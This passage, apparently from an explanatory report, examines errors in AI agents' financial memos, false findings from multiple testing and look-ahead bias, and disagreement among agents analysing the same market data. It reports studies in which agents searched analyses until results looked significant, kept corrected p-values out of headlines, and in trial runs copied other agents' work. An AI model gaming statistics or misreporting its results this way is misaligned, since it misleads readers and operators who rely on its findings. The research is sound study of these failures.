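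The systems were Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-flash. The paper describes all four as agents, though DeepSeek and Qwen each answered a single prompt containing the documents and chose no steps themselves. Each system received the company's official documents for the quarter, including the regulatory filing and the earnings release. The prompt specified 900 to 1,200 words plus a table of key figures, and ruled out web searches, outside knowledge, ratings and price targets.

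These conditions are easier than those most publishing agents face, because someone had already collected the right documents. An agent that also has to find its own sources has more opportunities to make mistakes.

Software then divided the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each one with the same documents. A claim is refuted if the documents contain evidence that directly contradicts it and matches it in company, period, measure, unit and accounting basis. A claim that only lacks evidence is not refuted. A report is contaminated if it contains at least one refuted claim, whether that claim is a trivial slip or a false profit figure.

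Depending on the agent, 1.17% to 1.77% of claims were refuted, but 36.94% to 41.11% of memos were contaminated. Price made little difference to contamination. At the rates Luo and colleagues give, a Codex memo cost about $1.50 and a Qwen memo about 4 cents, yet 37% of Codex memos and 41% of Qwen memos were contaminated.

Wrong values made up most of the refuted claims for every agent, from 61% for Codex to 88% for DeepSeek. Wrong growth figures accounted for another 6% to 25%. Codex also stated 132 times that a company had not disclosed something that was in the documents. Qwen made this mistake twice, and the other two agents never made it.

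An error rate of around 1% may still be about right for newer models. In the later *NumTrace* tests, the GPT-6 Astra agent gave the wrong meaning to 0.7% of its numbers from ordinary financial statements, and the Claude Opus 5.5 agent to 1.8%. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

### Can the labels be trusted?

The main finding depends on software having labelled the claims correctly. People reviewed 200 of the refuted labels, 50 from each agent, and confirmed 188, or 94%. If 6% of all refuted labels are wrong, the main finding changes only modestly. DeepSeek had 204 refuted claims, so about 12 would be mislabelled. Even if each of the 12 were the only refuted claim in its memo, correcting them would lower the agent's contamination rate only from 40% to 37%.

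The number of wrong claims that the software labelled as verified is a larger unknown. It labelled 33,878 claims as verified. Luo and colleagues sampled 500 of them for an audit, but the November 2026 version of the paper leaves the results blank. If just 1% of the verified claims were wrong, that would add about 339 errors to the 1,063 already found. Whether those errors would affect many more memos depends on which memos they were in.

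The paper reproduces in full a memo Codex wrote about Home Depot's quarter ending in early February 2025, and the memo's errors are a reason to want that audit. The software found 47 claims in the memo, seven of them refuted. Three of the seven repeat the same false statement, that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth (which excludes the effect of newly opened stores). The earnings release gives the figure as 0.8%.

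The memo's most misleading numbers, which are not among the seven, are in its section on the latest quarter. It lists sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for decor and $48.6 billion for hardlines such as tools. Home Depot's total sales that quarter were $39.7 billion, less than any one of these figures. They are evidently full-year figures, since they add up to $153.2 billion, close to the company's annual sales of $159.5 billion. The software labeled these claims partially verified.

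It also verified an operating cash flow of $19.8 billion for the "current period". That is half the quarter's sales and more than four times its operating income, so it is almost certainly another full-year figure. In the same memo, a statement that no listed driver had declined comes just after a reported 0.3% fall in decor sales. A careful reader could catch all three problems without opening a filing.

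An investment practitioner who read memos for the study found that some described events from after the quarter as established facts. The documents for the quarter neither confirm nor contradict such statements, so the software tends to label them unverified, and they do not count towards contamination. For explanations, the software checks whether the documents give a reason for a change in results, so a "verified" cause may be only the reason the company's managers chose to give.

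### From a claim's error rate to a memo's

A simple model explains how an error rate of 1% can spoil 40% of memos. Let *p* be the chance that any one claim is refuted. The chance that it is not refuted is 1 − *p*. If claims go wrong independently of each other, the chance that two claims both escape is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and for *n* claims it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The memo is contaminated in every other case, so:

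chance of at least one refuted claim = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At an error rate of 1.2% per claim, a post with five claims has about a 6% chance of containing at least one error, and a memo with 50 claims has a 45% chance. Halving the error rate to 0.6% would still leave the memo with a 26% chance. Getting the memo's chance below 5% would require an error rate of about one claim in a thousand.

Luo and colleagues give this formula but do not use it for predictions, because errors may cluster. Comparing it with their data shows how strongly they do:

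| Agent | Claims per memo | Refuted claims | Contaminated memos if errors were independent | Contaminated memos observed | Refuted claims per contaminated memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 37% | 3.02 |
| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 41% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41% | 1.54 |

The formula predicts a higher share of contaminated memos than was found for every agent. With 360 memos per agent, the gap of three percentage points for DeepSeek could be due to chance, but the gaps of about six points for Claude and Qwen probably aren't, and the gap of 31 points for Codex certainly isn't. The formula also introduces a small error by using the average number of claims per memo, because memos vary in length. For Codex, whose memos contain between 45 and 80 claims, correcting that error would lower the prediction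 by less than two points.

Clustering means that a memo with one refuted claim is more likely than average to contain another. Codex made the most errors overall, at 1.12 refuted claims per memo, but they were concentrated in fewer memos. At least one refuted claim appeared in 37% of its memos, and those memos averaged 3.02 each. Twenty-five Codex memos had six or more refuted claims, while no other agent had more than one such memo.

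The Home Depot memo suggests how this happens. A memo often repeats the same fact in its summary, table and conclusion, so one misunderstanding can produce three refuted claims, and 50 claims represent fewer than 50 independent chances of error. Codex's 132 false statements about non-disclosure fit this pattern and explain its higher error rate. Without them, 1.19% of its claims would be refuted, the same as for Qwen.

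Because false figures cluster in Codex memos, a reader who finds one should expect more and check the rest. Codex has a lower contamination rate, but its bad memos are considerably worse, so it is not the safest choice for every purpose.

### From a memo to a stream

An agent that publishes ten memos a day with a 40% contamination rate will publish an average of four contaminated memos a day, or 28 a week. Clustered errors don't change this average, but they do change how much the days vary. If memos go wrong independently, the chance that all ten are clean is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, which is roughly two days a year. If a broken data feed tends to spoil a whole day's memos at once, there will be more clean days and some much worse ones.

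The 40% rate applies to memos of around 50 claims and shouldn't be assumed for short posts. An agent that publishes one five-claim post an hour, with 1.2% of its claims refuted, would publish one or two contaminated posts a day out of 24. An operator could lower the contamination rate without correcting any errors by splitting each memo into ten short posts. Comparisons between streams therefore need the number of claims as well as the number of reports.

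Across all four agents, ten memos contain about 537 claims, of which roughly seven are refuted. The writing gives little indication of which seven, a problem that Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call a "fluency trap". To be sure of finding all seven, a reader has to check every claim.

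## False findings when an agent chooses its own tests

An agent may run hundreds of tests and publish only the most striking result, possibly without mentioning the others. That result, such as a pattern in Friday prices, can be due to chance even if the prices, code and p-value behind it are all correct, because a p-value is meant for a single test chosen before anyone looked at the data. A reader who checked every claim against the filings would still miss this error.

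### Two hundred tests a day

Suppose an agent tests 200 patterns a day, of which 10 are real. Its tests have 50% power, meaning that each real pattern has an even chance of giving a significant result. The threshold is 5%, so each of the other 190 patterns has a 5% chance of looking real. On an average day:

| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pattern | 5 | 5 | 10 |
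| No pattern | 9.5 | 180.5 | 190 |
| Total | 14.5 | 185.5 | 200 |

The agent announces an average of 14.5 findings a day, and 9.5 of them, or about 66%, are false. The false discovery rate is the expected share of announced findings that are false. It is far above 5% here because the empty patterns outnumber the real ones by 19 to one. If 100 of the 200 patterns were real, the same tests would give 50 true findings and 5 false ones, so about 9% would be false. Nobody knows what proportion of patterns are real in actual markets, but it is probably low for simple patterns, because traders who find one tend to trade on it until it disappears.

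If the agent publishes only its significant results, readers see only the first column of numbers. In a market with no real patterns, the agent would still announce 10 findings a day, each with a correctly calculated p-value below 5%, and its published output would look much the same.

Selective publication also exaggerates the size of true findings. At 50% power, a real pattern usually reaches significance only when chance makes it look larger than it is. If the errors are normally distributed, these published estimates are about 40% too large on average.

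A single test can also mislead if it doesn't suit the data. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks, describes an agent using GPT-5.4 that noticed extreme values in a cancer dataset but still fitted a straight line. The agent's code was valid, but the poor fit led it to report a false discovery. Market returns also contain many extreme values, so an agent analysing prices could easily make the same mistake.

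### Agents asked for a compelling finding

The 200-test agent is hypothetical, but recent experiments show that real agents do search for significant results. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each dataset covered 2,000 people and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured after 6 and 12 months. They asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, subgroup and model details.

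GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of the 99 usable runs. The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. A valid test fixed in advance would have given about 5%. The false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the data, not from faulty code. In a companion experiment, the programs Luna wrote gave significant results on only 4.1% to 5.9% of fresh datasets without effects.

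These trials were simulated and did not involve markets, and the prompt encouraged a search. But an operator who wants an interesting post every hour applies similar pressure, and the result also held on real data. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna the data from three published economics studies, altered so that the treatment could have no effect, and it reported a statistically significant effect 97% of the time.

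The agents' behaviour depends on the task. When asked for the most statistically compelling result in a 1990s survey of fast-food restaurants, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to choose the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data, and its choices showed no sign of favouring significant results. But the same model produced a false finding in 74% of the simulated trials. An operator therefore can't conclude from one good run that an agent doesn't search for significant results.

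Reading the finished report is a poor way to catch false findings. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned agents opposing beliefs and had each agent fit 100 statistical models and report one. The agents' conclusions tended to follow their assigned beliefs, even on data scrambled to remove any effect. An AI review for major errors passed 86% of the reports, and most of the experts who rated a sample passed 78% of it. The influence of assigned beliefs seems to have been temporary, since Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced it with the model that Miao and colleagues used but not with two newer ones. However, one of these, Luna, found something significant in almost every dataset with no real effect.

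### Repeated looks at growing data

An agent can have the same problem with only one question. Suppose it tests every evening whether a share has beaten the index since January, and publishes the first time the p-value falls below 5%. If the share has no real advantage, the chance of a false finding is 5% after one test, 14% after five, 19% after 10 and 25% after 20, according to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. After 100 tests it is 37%.

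Twenty independent tests at the 5% significance level have a 64% chance of giving at least one false alarm. The chance is lower when an agent tests the same pattern every evening for 20 evenings, because each test reuses almost all the data from the one before. Even so, an agent that follows 50 worthless patterns this way should expect to announce 12 or 13 of them. The risk keeps growing with more tests, and *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* puts it at 100% for infinitely many.

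The figures come from medicine and assume normally distributed results and equally spaced looks at the data. Markets fit neither assumption well, since a single day of panic can move a price more than a quiet month does. The percentages will differ for prices, but the danger of checking repeatedly until a result appears is the same.

### The best of many backtests

An agent may also try many trading rules on past prices and publish the one that did best. Analysts often rank rules by the Sharpe ratio, which divides a rule's average return above that of cash by the volatility of its returns. A worthless rule has a true ratio of zero before costs, but its measured ratio will be above or below that by luck. Among *N* independent worthless rules, the best measured ratio will on average be about:

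*s* × [(1 − *γ*) × *z*(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* × *z*(1 − 1/(*N* × *e*))]

Here *s* is the standard error of one ratio, *γ* is about 0.577, *e* is about 2.718, and *z*(*q*) is the point below which a fraction *q* of a standard normal distribution lies. For 200 rules the two *z* values are 2.58 and 2.90, and the formula gives about 2.8 standard errors.

Over ten years, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 divided by the square root of 10, or 0.32. The best of 200 worthless rules will therefore show a ratio of nearly 0.9. By comparison, a fund holding the main US share index had a ratio of 0.42 over the ten years from 2007 to 2016, according to *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026). With one year of data, the best worthless rule would show about 2.8.

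Gencay also had an agent do the searching. The agent, which used GPT-4.1, composed 100 strategies and tested them on US shares from 2017 to 2021. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts. On data from 2022 to 2025, which the agent had never seen, the strategy's ratio fell to 0.18. It earned 4.7% over those four years, while holding the shares earned 40.8%.

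The deflated Sharpe ratio is meant to catch such cases before the new data arrive. It estimates the probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above the figure from the formula, rather than above zero, and allows for the extreme returns common in markets. For the agent's search, that figure was 1.21. The estimated probability for its best strategy was 0.86, below the 0.95 needed to pass.

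A strategy can fail this test and still have value. Gencay points out that a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 needs about 11 years of data before its record clearly differs from zero. The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If many of an agent's 200 rules are small variations on one idea, there are effectively fewer than 200 independent trials, and the formula sets the hurdle too high.

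Researchers rarely correct for the number of trials they run. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, reviewed 18 studies of language models in trading and found no such correction in any of the evaluations they coded. One system, FinMem, used whichever risk setting had earned the most during the test period itself. Its evaluation also included five repeated runs, but these measure how much the results vary and do not correct for choosing a favourable setting.

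### Using information from the future

Neither the deflated Sharpe ratio nor testing on fresh data will catch look-ahead bias, the use of information that was not available on the date being simulated. Gencay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 afterwards, and it passed the deflated Sharpe test with a score of 1.00.

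Real backtests can leak future information in subtle ways. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested a rule that buys a share for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.067% per trade when the backtest used each headline's publication time and traded at the next opening. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the market had closed. The first backtest had in effect traded on them at the closing price, before they were published.

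A language model may also have been trained on text about what happened after the date of the backtest. Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real movements was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which was within the margin of error of zero.

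Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) measured how much a model's memory of past events contributes to its forecasts from news headlines in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up, gone down or was "unknown". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when news of a government loan sent the shares up by as much as 318%, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

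The model's forecasts from headlines were more accurate for companies and dates it seemed to recall. An increase of one standard deviation in apparent recall strengthened the link between forecast and return by about 32% of its usual size. Gao and colleagues found no such effect for 2024, after the model's training data ended.

Memory of later text doesn't fully explain the models' test results. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared models trained only on text from before each test date with versions also trained on later text. The later text raised the Sharpe ratio of the paper's own model from 3.20 to 3.65 but didn't improve the results of one other family of models.

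Comparing a trading system's results from before and after its model's training data ended also requires care. *Profit Mirage* (2025) found that five systems built on GPT-4o all did worse in late 2024, after the cutoff, than in mid-2021. The study chose two periods with comparable market conditions, but Xu and colleagues warn that a fall in performance can't by itself prove memorisation, because the market has changed too.

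An operator can prevent the timing leak by storing when each item became public and hiding from the agent anything that came out after the date being tested. Wang's check for leaks replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, then tests whether the data the agent sees up to that day stays the same. It caught all 48 leaks he planted, but only when the chosen days were days on which the agent made a decision. The check can't detect what the model remembers from training. The safest defence against that is to test only on dates after training ended, which for a new model may leave just a few months of prices.

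### A log of every test

Correcting for an agent's search requires knowing how large the search was. Software has to record this, because agents count their own tests badly. In the restaurant survey, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and applied a standard correction that raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In 200 runs on scrambled versions of the same data, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252. The count depends on which analyses the agent happened to pursue after seeing the data, but a valid correction has to cover every analysis it might have reported.

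Readers may miss even a good correction. In the simulated trials, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in the written report. But none of the four agents ever gave the corrected p-value as its headline result, and that value appeared in the report's opening for only 7% to 25% of significant findings.

Gencay's agent could test a strategy only through one channel, which recorded every attempt. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) logged 545 trials and had 139 days of test data, so one of its strategies needed a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, to match the best result expected by chance from 545 worthless strategies. The log included trials that were not trading strategies, which raises this threshold. But a log misses informal searching, such as an agent looking at a chart before deciding what to test.

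Researchers often preregister an analysis, publishing the plan before running it, to guard against searching through tests for a favorable result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this fails if someone can run the analysis, look at the result and revise the plan before registering it. It proposes registering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. An agent that publishes market analysis can do something simpler, which is to register a test today and apply it to next month's prices.

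Gunsilius and colleagues offer a correction that doesn't require counting the tests an agent tried. They rerun the agent many times on random parts of the data and check whether it chooses the original analysis more often when that analysis gives a p-value as low as the original one. If it chooses the analysis equally often either way, the p-value stays the same. In the restaurant survey, Luna chose its original analysis again in 12.6% of the reruns where the p-value was that low and 7.2% of the others, so the correction raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043.

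In the simulated trials, this method cut Luna's false findings from 98% to 5.1%, but it took 640 reruns per analysis. With 240 reruns, it detected a moderate true effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test fixed in advance. The method works only if the agent behaves similarly on smaller samples and those samples resemble the original data. Randomly removing trading days would disrupt the order of price movements, so a market version would have to sample continuous periods.

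### Correcting a batch

If an agent has a complete log and finishes 200 tests before publishing, it can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The operator picks an acceptable false discovery rate, say 10%. Software then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 10% × 1/200, or 0.0005, the second with 0.0010, the third with 0.0015, and so on. It finds the last p-value at or below its limit and reports that result and every one before it.

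Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0007, 0.0018, 0.0019 and 0.0060, and the rest are above their limits. The third is above its limit of 0.0015, but the fourth is below its limit of 0.0020, so the agent announces the first four.

If the 10 real patterns in the earlier example are equally strong, a rough calculation suggests that this procedure would cut the agent's announcements from 14.5 a day to a little over one. The agent would miss most of the real patterns, but on average at least nine out of ten announcements would be true.

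This guarantee requires valid p-values and tests that are independent or tend to err in the same direction. Tests on shares that rise and fall together often err in the same direction, but a rule that buys banks and sells technology shares will err in the opposite direction to one that does the reverse. A stricter version, BHY, allows any kind of dependence between tests, but makes every limit about 5.9 times smaller for 200 tests. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) reports the argument for using BHY in finance, which is that limiting the rate of false discoveries is more reasonable there than trying to avoid every one.

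Valid p-values are the harder requirement to meet. Calm and volatile periods in markets tend to cluster, so a formula that treats each day as independent can give p-values that are too small, and no correction for the number of tests fixes this error.

### An endless sequence of tests

An agent that runs hourly never has a complete batch of results. It could reapply the procedure whenever new results arrive, but *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) notes that this can keep changing past decisions. The agent might publish a finding on Monday and have to withdraw it on Thursday because of unrelated tests in between.

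One simple solution is to divide a fixed error budget *α* among all future tests. If test number *t* gets the threshold 6*α*/(*π*²*t*²), the thresholds never add up to more than *α*, however long the agent runs, because the sum of 1/*t*² over all *t* is *π*²/6. The chance of ever announcing a false finding is then at most *α*, even if the tests depend on each other.

The thresholds shrink quickly. With *α* at 5%, the threshold is 0.03 for the first test, 0.0003 for the tenth and about 0.000003 for the hundredth. A real pattern that had a 50% chance of being detected at the usual threshold would have about a 0.3% chance at test 100. An agent running 200 tests a day would reach that test by noon on the first day.

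Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, lets an agent regain part of its budget. In the original version, a failed test at threshold *a* reduces the budget by *a*/(1 − *a*), and a significant result adds a fixed reward. Suppose the starting budget and the reward are both 0.05, and the agent tests at a threshold of 0.01. After three failures it has about 0.020 left. If the fourth test is significant, it has about 0.070. Robertson and colleagues explain that each discovery increases the number of announced findings, so a few more of them can be false without raising the share that are false. An agent that keeps making discoveries can go on testing indefinitely.

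A later method called LORD bases its thresholds on the times of earlier discoveries. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) describes a version with a starting budget and a reward that together must not exceed the target rate. If each is 2.5% and is allocated by the shrinking schedule above, a first discovery at test 99 gives test 100 a threshold of about 0.015, which is 5,000 times larger than under the fixed schedule. Without another discovery, the threshold falls to about 0.00015 by test 109.

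*SAFFRON* (2018) introduces a refinement that estimates how much of the budget is going to patterns that don't exist. It deducts nothing from the budget for tests whose p-values fall below a preset level, often 0.5, but adds less back after each discovery. The refinement helps most when many of the tested patterns are real, so an agent searching efficient markets may gain little.

The original guarantees for LORD and SAFFRON assumed independent p-values. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extended the guarantees to tests that are positively related to others nearby in the sequence. Tests of two technology shares in the same hour may meet this condition. The extension doesn't cover an agent that reuses the same ten years of prices every hour, because its tests stay related however far apart they are in the sequence.

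### E-values and continuous monitoring

Online methods control errors across many questions, but an agent that checks one share every evening needs a test that stays valid however often it looks, and e-values provide one. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no real effect. It can be thought of as the payoff from a bet that the result is not due to luck.

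For the share that rose on 15 of 20 Fridays, the agent starts with an imaginary $1 and bets each Friday that the price will rise. Each rise multiplies its money by 1.4 and each fall by 0.6. If rises and falls are equally likely, the average multiplier is 1, so the agent can't expect to gain. If its money grows, that is evidence that rises are more likely than falls.

Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can make the agent rich. If its wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative and can't grow on average when there is no effect, then:

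chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/*α* ≤ *α*

For *α* = 5%, the target is $20. If the agent stops betting as soon as it has $20, its average wealth can't exceed $1, so it can reach $20 at most one time in 20. This limit holds for as long as the agent runs, so it can check every week, or every hour if the bets are hourly, and announce the pattern as soon as it reaches the target. Testing at the usual threshold each time would give a false alarm in 25% of cases after 20 tests.

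After 15 rises and 5 falls, the agent has 1.4^15 × 0.6^5, or about $12.10. This is short of $20, although the ordinary test gave a p-value of 2.1%. This test has somewhat less power because it lets the agent look at the results at any time. Two more rises would bring the wealth to about $23.70. The agent could also have announced the pattern earlier if the first nine results had all been rises.

Dividing 1 by the highest wealth so far also gives a p-value, which stays valid no matter when the agent stops. An agent following many patterns can then compare each pattern's p-value with its LORD threshold. A threshold of 0.015 would require wealth of about $67.

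*e-GAI* (2025) adapts LORD and SAFFRON to use e-values directly. Its proof does not require independent tests, but each e-value must be a fair bet given everything that has already happened.

That condition can fail in two ways. First, if shares of this kind rise on 55% of days, the Friday bet gains 4% a week on average even with no Friday effect, and the 5% limit no longer holds. Second, the limit fails if the agent sets its stake after seeing the price. An agent that found a pattern in ten years of history can't bet on those same years as if the outcome were unknown, so it has to start with $1 on the next Friday.

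## Why agents given the same data reach different results

Two agents can each run a single test, planned in advance and free of mistakes, and still reach different results. Suppose both have ten years of trades in one fund and have to find out whether trading in it grew. One adds up the dollars that changed hands and the other counts the shares. If the price has risen, the dollar total can go up while the share count goes down. The data don't determine which measure to use, so each agent has made an analytical choice, which is a decision with several defensible options. An agent that reads dollars as thousands of dollars has instead made a mistake, because the filing's rules specify the unit.

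A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if the analyst collected the data again. Menkveld and colleagues (2024), in *Nonstandard Errors*, coined the term "nonstandard error" for the spread in results that arises because analysts make different choices on the same data. They measure it by the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the results.

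In one study, 164 research teams used the same 720 million trades in futures on a European share index to test six hypotheses, including that market efficiency had not changed. For every hypothesis, some teams found a statistically significant increase and others a statistically significant decrease, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *New publication*. The interquartile range of the teams' estimates was about as large as a typical team's standard error, so each team's stated margin of error left out another source of uncertainty of similar size. The teams also underestimated how much they would disagree.

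### 150 agents and one fund

Copies of one model share the same training, so agents might be expected to disagree less. Gao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* with 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, of which 100 used the model Sonnet 4.6 and 50 used Opus 4.6. Each agent had every trade and quote from 2015 to 2024 in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and had to estimate the average yearly change in six features of the market. The agents chose their own measures, wrote their own code and worked in sealed containers. In trial runs without the containers, some had found and copied other agents' work.

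The agents first worked alone. Two AI reviewers then criticised each report in writing, and the agent that wrote it revised it. Finally, every agent read the five reports that the reviewers had scored highest and revised its own again. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558, while the human study took an estimated 27 years of work.

| Feature of the market | Median yearly change, working alone | IQR, working alone | IQR after AI review | IQR after reading top reports | Choice that explains most of the initial variance |
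|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 | Signed or absolute values (17%) |
| Quoted bid-ask spread | −6.21% | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 | Logarithms or plain values (88%) |
| Realised bid-ask spread | 4.75% | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 | How to weight trades (14%) |
| Trading volume | 5.84% | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 | Dollars or shares (95%) |
| Volatility | 3.08% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 | Logarithms or plain values (21%) |
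| Price impact of trades | −10.31% | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 | Definition of price impact (62%) |

The 150 agents agreed most where their instructions were most exact. The instructions defined the quoted bid-ask spread as the gap between the best prices offered by buyers and sellers, and every agent found that it had narrowed. The instructions did not define market efficiency or say how to measure volume, and the agents agreed less on both.

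Even a small computational choice could reverse a result. Many agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, which shows how far one return predicts the next and is zero in an ideally efficient market. Some tracked the autocorrelation itself, and others tracked its distance from zero. If autocorrelation moves from −0.05 to −0.10, its value falls but its distance from zero grows. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), a later account of the experiment, reports median changes of −0.6% a year for agents that used the signed value and +1.6% for those that used the distance.

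For four of the six questions, the interquartile range of the agents' results was more than three times the median agent's standard error. The margin of error in a single report would not have shown a reader how far apart the other reports were.

### Did trading in the fund rise or fall?

To measure trading volume, 90 agents counted dollars and found a median rise of 6.09% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a median fall of 4.60% a year. Both results can be correct because dollar volume is the number of shares traded multiplied by their price. The two trends are consistent if the average price rose by about 11% a year (1.061 / 0.954 ≈ 1.11).

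The IQR of 10.69 is the gap between the agents that counted dollars and those that counted shares. Because 40% of the agents counted shares, the 25th percentile falls in that lower group and the 75th in the dollar group. Within each group the agents barely differed, with an IQR of 0.25 for dollars and 0.11 for shares, so this one choice explains 95% of the variance. Averaging all the estimates would give a rise of about 1.8% a year, which describes neither dollars nor shares. All 150 estimates were statistically significant, so a reader could not have spotted the disagreement from the p-values.

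The choice also depended on the model. Half of the Sonnet agents counted dollars, compared with 80% of the Opus agents. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex, 34 counted shares. The question was just as ambiguous, but nearly all the Codex agents resolved it the same way, so their IQR for volume was only 1.69. An operator who switched from Opus to Codex could therefore report that volume was rising and later that it was falling, when only the measure had changed.

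### Why review didn't help and imitation did

AI review changed many reports but hardly changed the spread between them. After reading the criticism, 42% of the agents changed at least one measure and 44% moved an estimate by more than half a percentage point. The changes had no common direction. On volume, 41% of the agents moved towards the median and 40% moved away from it.

Each agent had received different criticism, so there was little reason to expect their results to converge. A reviewer can point out a weak calculation, but can't tell from the data whether the person asking meant dollars or shares. Among the human teams, the interquartile range of results fell by 47% over four stages. This is only a rough comparison with the agents, because the human teams also read the best papers during those stages and most of the questions were different.

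Reading the top reports had a much larger effect. Four of the five defined price impact trade by trade, and one used the Amihud ratio, which compares price movements with the value traded. Of the 60 agents that had used the Amihud ratio, 58 switched to the majority's definition, and the IQR fell by 80%. The results for volume suggest that this was not a sensible response to better work. Two of the top reports measured volume in dollars, two in shares and one by the number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had counted dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had counted shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 agents kept their original measure.

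If the agents had learned from the reports which measure was better, most of those that switched should have switched to that measure. Instead, they switched in both directions, which looks like copying and left the interquartile range (IQR) at 10.69. Copying can even widen the spread. On efficiency, 62 of the 87 agents that had used autocorrelation switched to the variance ratio, a measure in the top reports that compares price swings over short and long periods. They calculated it inconsistently, and the IQR more than doubled.

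The scores used to select the top reports also came from AI reviewers, and Gao and Xiao did not test whether those reviewers simply preferred certain methods. An operator who runs ten agents and lets them read each other's drafts may therefore get ten matching reports that provide little more evidence than one.

### Running every defensible version

A multiverse analysis repeats a calculation under every combination of defensible options. Gao and Xiao built a system of agents to do this, a method they call agentic multiverse analysis. One agent lists the options, and another rates them and chooses the significance test before anyone has seen a result. A third runs the combinations that remain, and a fourth checks the code. They tried the method on ten published studies from a management journal. It cost a median of $56 per study and took about three hours of agent time.

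The system reproduced the original estimates of all ten studies, but support for their conclusions varied widely. For one study of a policy change, all 216 versions of the analysis gave an effect in the published direction. Of the distinct results, 58% were statistically significant under the study's own definition of the outcome, compared with 2% under an alternative definition. For two other studies, no version was significant in the published direction. In five of the ten studies, the text contained a specific assurance of robustness that the study's own data did not support.

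In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) then applied the method to 324 finance papers that studied natural experiments, events such as a rule change that affects some companies and not others. The agents estimated 62,409 versions. On average, 68% of a paper's versions kept the published direction, but only 25% also had a p-value below 10%. In 16% of the papers that claimed an effect in a given direction, the claim depended on a single choice. It held in at least half of the versions under one option and in at most a tenth under another.

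The 25% figure probably makes the papers look more fragile than they are. The agents found the original data or code for only 20 papers and had to rebuild the data for the rest, sometimes from different sources. They reproduced 42% of the main estimates. Average support was 41% for the claims they could reproduce and 14% for the others, and some of that difference may come from faulty reconstruction.

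Comparing results within the reproduced papers avoids much of this problem. Each paper's own version, tested with the agents' chosen method, supported the claim 81% of the time. Support fell to 64% when one choice changed and to 47% when three or more changed. Even a reproducible result can therefore depend heavily on choices that a reader never sees.

### Reporting a range

Gao and Xiao argue that nobody should treat a single agent's estimate as definitive, and that agents should report results over the range of defensible choices. Their argument is strong for published market analysis, because a reader who sees one number in one report can't tell whether another careful agent would have found the opposite. A range shows this and makes it harder for an agent to publish only its most striking results.

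Anyone reporting a range of results should state which choice produces it. "Trading in the fund rose 6.1% a year in dollars and fell 4.6% a year in shares" tells readers what happened, while "between −4.6% and +6.1% a year" sounds as if nobody knows. When the choices hardly matter, as with the quoted bid-ask spread, reporting the range gives readers a good reason to trust the result.

An hourly agent can't run a full multiverse analysis for every post, because each analysis would take more than an hour and 24 a day at $56 each would cost $1,344. But recalculating volume in both dollars and shares takes only a few lines of code. The operator could save the full analysis for questions the agent returns to often.

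### Some choices are better than others

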